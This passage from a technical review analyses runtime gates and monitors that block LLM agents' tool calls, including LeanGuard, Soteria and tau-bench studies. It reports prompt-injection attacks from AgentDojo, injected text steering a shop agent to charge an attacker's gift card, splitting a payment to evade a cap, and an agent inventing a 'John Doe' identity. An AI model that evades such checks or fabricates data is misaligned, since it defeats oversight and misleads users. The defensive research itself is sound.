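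The result for the stove also depends on which facts define a state. The example includes whether ten minutes have passed but not how many minutes remain, so a robot that has been away for one minute is in the same state as one that has been away for nine, and $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.86 for both. For traffic laws with deadlines, Wang, Wei and colleagues add a countdown with a separate state for each tenth of a second, which avoids this problem but makes the model larger.

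They acknowledge that the predictions can be wrong if the states leave out delayed effects or other dependence on history. For example, if an agent schedules a job to email a confidential file at midnight, and no state records scheduled jobs, $P_{\text{safe}}$ stays the same until the email has been sent. ReGuard also judges an output by its long-term consequences, and it similarly depends on what its simulator includes.

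## What blocking or replacing an action does to the agent

When a gate refuses the £6,200 payment, no money moves, but the agent's next prompt contains the refusal. The agent might then ask a manager for approval, tell the employee that it cannot pay, or propose two payments of £3,100. The enforcer's verdict therefore affects which proposals the enforcer judges next.

Ray's enforcement theorem treats a refused call as a step with no effect. Ray acknowledges that this leaves out the delay a refusal causes, the agent's memory of it, and any retries. The simplification is harmless for a rule that software can check exactly. For example, a gate enforcing the daily cap refuses every transfer above it, whatever led the agent to propose the transfer. The simplification matters for fallible judges, because researchers usually measure their error rates on proposals that agents make when nothing blocks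 them.

Blocking one action can also make later ones impossible. The guard in *LEANGUARD* checks each tool call against rules written in the language of the proof checker Lean. In one test, agents had permission to read records but not to change them. In the medical tasks, the guard blocked the call to register the patient, so most later calls referred to a patient who did not exist. The success rate on harmless medical tasks fell from 45.9% to 0.3%.

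### Two agents that differ only after a refusal

Ray shows with a two-step example that no amount of data from unguarded runs can predict how much a gate will interfere with an agent. In the example, two agents each make two proposals, and the judge gives every proposal the same score. The first proposal is a violation with probability q. If the gate allows it, the second proposal is always permitted. The agents differ only if the gate blocks the first proposal. Agent A then proposes something permitted, while agent B proposes another violation with probability p.

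Without a gate, the two agents behave identically. To rule out violations completely, a gate must block the first proposal from both. It can then allow A's second proposal but must block B's. The cost is the expected number of permitted proposals that the gate blocks:

$$\text{cost}_A = 1-q \qquad\quad \text{cost}_B = (1-q) + (1-p)$$

With q = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the cost is 0.8 for A and 1.3 for B. Someone with only the judge's scores and the unguarded runs could not tell whether the agent was A or B.

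A second example shows how a gate can seem much safer than it is. The first proposal gets a high score 40% of the time, and 80% of these proposals are violations. The rest get a low score, and 20% of them are violations. The run ends if the gate allows the first proposal. Otherwise, the agent makes a second proposal, which always gets a low score. But if the blocked proposal had a high score, the second one is a violation 60% of the time.

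Without a gate, 44% of runs contain a violation. Blocking high scores appears to reduce this to 12%, since only the violations with low scores get through. When the retries are included, the risk is

$$\underbrace{0.6 \times 0.2}_{\text{low score, allowed}} + \underbrace{0.4 \times 0.6}_{\text{high score, blocked, then retried}} = 0.36$$

A blocked call has no effect on the outside world, but it is evidence about the agent's next proposal, so a gate that keeps a record of what it has blocked can block fewer permitted proposals. With the risk held at 5%, a gate that stores the first score blocks an average of 0.55 permitted proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and the step number.

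### Running the agent with the gate in place

Ray also ran an agent on AgentDojo with a gate checking each call before it took effect. The agent was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the benchmark planted an attacker's instructions in the data that it read. Two gates used different judges and thresholds:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
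| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped most attacks, but it also blocked most other calls. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet this gate blocked 85% of calls and reduced task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. In the banking tasks, it blocked 91% of calls, but task completion fell only from 38.2% to 37.5%. The share of blocked calls therefore poorly predicts how much useful work a gate prevents.

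Ray then repeated the 389 runs from the three groups of tasks in which attacks had succeeded, and compared each run with its gated counterpart. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate, and five succeeded only with it. For the other gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray's explanation for the attacks that succeeded only with a gate is that a refusal can divert the agent onto a path where a different attack works.

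Ray treats these new attacks as proof of feedback, but some may be due to chance. Two sets of unguarded runs on the same 389 cases produced 45 and 38 successful attacks, so at least seven outcomes changed without a gate. Chance could therefore explain five new attacks. The 22 new attacks seem less likely to be due to chance, but estimating how many to expect by chance would require repeated unguarded runs.

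### Telling the agent which rule it broke

An agent that receives a bare denial learns only that its call did not run. *LEANGUARD* compares this with a denial that also includes the broken rule and a hint. In one example, text planted in a tool's output leads a shop's agent to try to charge the cost of an exchange to an attacker's gift card. The guard blocks the call because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the card is not on the account. The hint is to ask the customer, and after the customer confirms, the guard allows a corrected call.

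The researchers tested both kinds of denial on 278 customer service tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with five Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters:

| | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | – | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later carried out within the rules | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
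| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

After 30% of bare denials, the agent's next attempt was the identical call, which the guard denied again. The same thing happened after 22% of denials with an explanation. Agents that recovered from a denial completed about three quarters of their tasks with either kind of message, while those that did not recover completed about 35%. An explanation therefore seems to help by making recovery more common.

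The effect on completed tasks is less certain. The loss from unexplained denials is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but the two-point advantage of explaining them could be (p = 0.13). The largest model did worse with explanations, but mostly on tasks where it never received a denial, so the explanations cannot have caused that part of the difference.

Explaining why an action was blocked can also help an agent evade the rule. The message "Payments over £5,000 need approval" helps an honest agent find the right next step, but it also shows an evasive agent how large each part of a split payment can be. A gate that explains its rules this way has even more need to keep a running total of payments.

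### What is a "nearby" tool call?

A safety filter can replace a forbidden speed with the nearest permitted one. The nearest permitted payment for the £6,200 invoice is £5,000, but a part payment may not be what anyone wants. Asking a manager for approval is probably closer to the employee's intention, although it uses a different tool and moves no money.

*LEANGUARD* avoids measuring distance. For each denied call with arguments x, someone supplies a finite list C of possible edits and a condition, EditOK, for which edits preserve the user's intent. Software then looks for an edited version x′ such that

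$$x' \in C \;\wedge\; \text{EditOK}(x, x') \;\wedge\; \text{the policy allows } x'$$

The search tries up to 32 edits in order of preference and returns the first one it can prove the policy allows. For example, if an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70, the search can reduce the amount to 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount.

The researchers ran this search on every policy denial from the guarded τ²-bench runs. They first sorted the denials by what would have solved the problem:

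| What the agent needed | Denials |
|---|---|
| Different arguments | 252 |
| A tool from its own set | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because it had already done the action | 191 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

Editing the arguments could help with only the first group. The search found a permitted version for 88 of those 252 calls, or about 5% of all 1,613 denials, and took a median of 2 milliseconds. Most repairs were simple, with 64 sending a refund to the original payment method and 18 paying for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate.

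The customer may have little to decide about the first repair, because the shop's policy determines where a refund must go. The second, paying by card instead of with a certificate, spends the customer's money, and some customers would rather keep their original flight. The proof shows that the policy allows the new call and that the edit meets the written condition, but it cannot show that the condition matches what the customer wants. LeanGuard already ties a customer's approval to the exact arguments the customer was shown, and it would be sensible to require the same for repaired calls.

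The search ran after the agents had finished, so its effect on them is unknown. Agents that later made the repaired call themselves completed the task in 16 of 22 cases, compared with 7 of the other 66. The agents that made the call may have been doing better anyway, so this is only weak evidence that automatic repairs would help.

### Giving the agent another route

After most of the denials in that table, the agent needed to take another step rather than supply a different argument. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a plan to return to when a monitor blocks a call.

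Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight booking. The airline's policy requires the agent to check that the customer has not already flown part of the trip. Soteria works as follows:

1. **Plan.** A language model writes a plan with steps, conditions and branches. It can include ready-made procedures for common jobs such as refunds.
2. **Verify.** Before the agent calls any tool, a program verifier checks whether every path through the plan obeys the policy and whether the plan can get stuck. If the plan omits the check for flown segments, the verifier rejects it and the model tries again, up to eight times.
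3. **Run.** The agent receives the plan as a flowchart, which gets shorter as results arrive. A monitor separately checks each proposed call against the policy.
4. **Recover.** If the agent skips ahead and tries to cancel, the monitor blocks the call. The flowchart still shows the missing check as the next step.

The agent can depart from the plan as long as it obeys the policy. If the customer also asks about another booking, the agent can look it up even though the plan has no such step. A stricter mode would block the lookup.

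A plan can also cover requirements that a gate cannot enforce alone. For example, one rule in the tests requires an agent to read a file back after writing it. Soteria verifies that every successful path through the plan includes this read, and when the task ends, it checks for unfinished steps.

On 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, the results were:

| Model | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without a violation, no guardrail | Completed without a violation, Soteria |
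|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48% | 34% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 28% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 30% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 52% | 88% |

As with Agent-C, the absence of violations is expected, so the number of completed tasks is more informative. Completion did not rise in every setting. On longer tasks with files and documents, Opus completed 30.2% without a guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria. Only 11.6% of the unguarded runs both succeeded and followed the rules, so Soteria still produced more runs that did both.

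He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time. With a verified plan but no monitor, Gemini completed 62% of the airline tasks, but only 38% without a violation. Adding the monitor removed every violation and left the total at 62%, so blocking did not reduce the number of completed tasks overall. They did not test the monitor without a plan, so we can't tell how much the plan helped agents recover from blocks. The benefit may come mainly from having a good plan to begin with.

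On the airline tasks, Opus cost $0.80 per task with Soteria and $0.32 without it, partly because Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies. On the longer tasks, which needed only one plan, Soteria reduced the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

The gains from Soteria and from LeanGuard's explanations are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different models and wrote their own versions of the rules.

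### When blocking costs successes and when it adds them

In the driving tests, a monitor that could only stop the car did not help it reach its goal. The results of two studies of customer service agents seem to conflict on whether blocking tool calls also fails to help agents reach their goals.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. In the guarded version, the same model plans, proposes each action, and checks it against the policy. If the check rejects three proposals in a row, the system accepts the last one so the conversation can continue.

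| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | Success, with verifier | Success without a violation, with verifier | Tokens used, relative to no verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

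The verifier clearly adds computation, though some of the increase comes from the planning stage rather than from enforcement. Final success hardly changed. The paper's subtitle refers to a trade-off that depends on the "horizon", meaning the number of conversational turns allowed rather than the length of the task. After five turns, GPT-OSS had completed 16.0% of airline tasks without the verifier and 9.3% with it. After 15 turns, the figures were 22.7% and 22.0%. A short turn limit would therefore make the verifier appear to hurt performance on airline tasks. On retail tasks, however, the agent with the verifier had completed slightly more after five turns.

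In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that blocking actions increased success. They added four gates to the airline tasks in τ²-bench. Each gate is a short program that checks a proposed change against the airline's database, for instance to see whether a booking qualifies for cancellation. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same increase.

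The gates helped because the airline's tools carry out any correctly formatted request, even one the policy forbids. In 78% of the failures without gates, the agent left the database in the wrong state and no tool reported an error. Blocking a forbidden cancellation keeps the booking intact and signals to the agent that something is wrong.

Both findings can hold because they depend on what would have happened without the block. Let f be the share of runs in which an enforcer blocks something, u the chance that such a run would have succeeded without the enforcer, and r the chance that it succeeds with the enforcer in place. If the enforcer has no effect on other runs, the change in the success rate is

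$$\Delta = f\,(r-u)$$

A forbidden cancellation usually leaves the database wrong, so the run would have failed even if the gate had allowed it. With u close to zero, even occasional recovery after a block raises the success rate. On the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, which accounts for about ten points of the overall 12.4-point gain. The change on the other 24 tasks could be due to chance.

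Many violations in the study by Sah and colleagues did not prevent success. In one run, a customer was reluctant to share identifying details, so the agent invented a customer called John Doe with the postcode 12345. The test system accepted this, and the agent reached the correct final state, so the benchmark counted the run as a success. Blocking the invented identity would have made the run fail unless the agent then obtained the real details.

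Without the verifier, every successful GPT-OSS run contained a violation. An enforcer that blocked every violation would have reduced the success rate to zero unless the agent recovered. With the verifier, success stayed about the same because many violations still got through. Sah and colleagues calculate that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden proposals, but this is hard to reconcile with their audit, which found invented identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS's retail runs. The study therefore shows how an unreliable verifier affects success, but provides less evidence about the effect of reliable enforcement.

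The checks also differ in quality. The language model verifier sometimes rejected calls that agents needed to identify a customer, because it confused them with calls that change data. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly, and produced nearly all of the improvement. But fixed code does not guarantee accuracy, since another gate, for baggage changes, was right in only 2 of 42 cases.

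Reddy and colleagues point out other limits. In one task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. The gates' refusals also include explanations, so some of the gain may come from the explanation rather than the block. The researchers did not test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would work as well. A more forceful prompt would probably not help in one of their cases, where a customer lies about the facts of a booking to get a cancellation. The lie does not affect the gate because it checks the database.

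In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools already reject many forbidden requests, and adding gates brought no improvement. On eight of these tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates. The drop could be due to chance, and a programming error in one gate largely explains it.

LeanGuard's results show a similar pattern. With explained denials, its success rate rose by 2.4 percentage points on airline tasks and fell by 7.9 on retail tasks. Redundant checks may be part of the reason, but LeanGuard's retail rule on how often an agent can modify an order was also stricter than the shop's own policy, and it contributed to 158 blocked calls.
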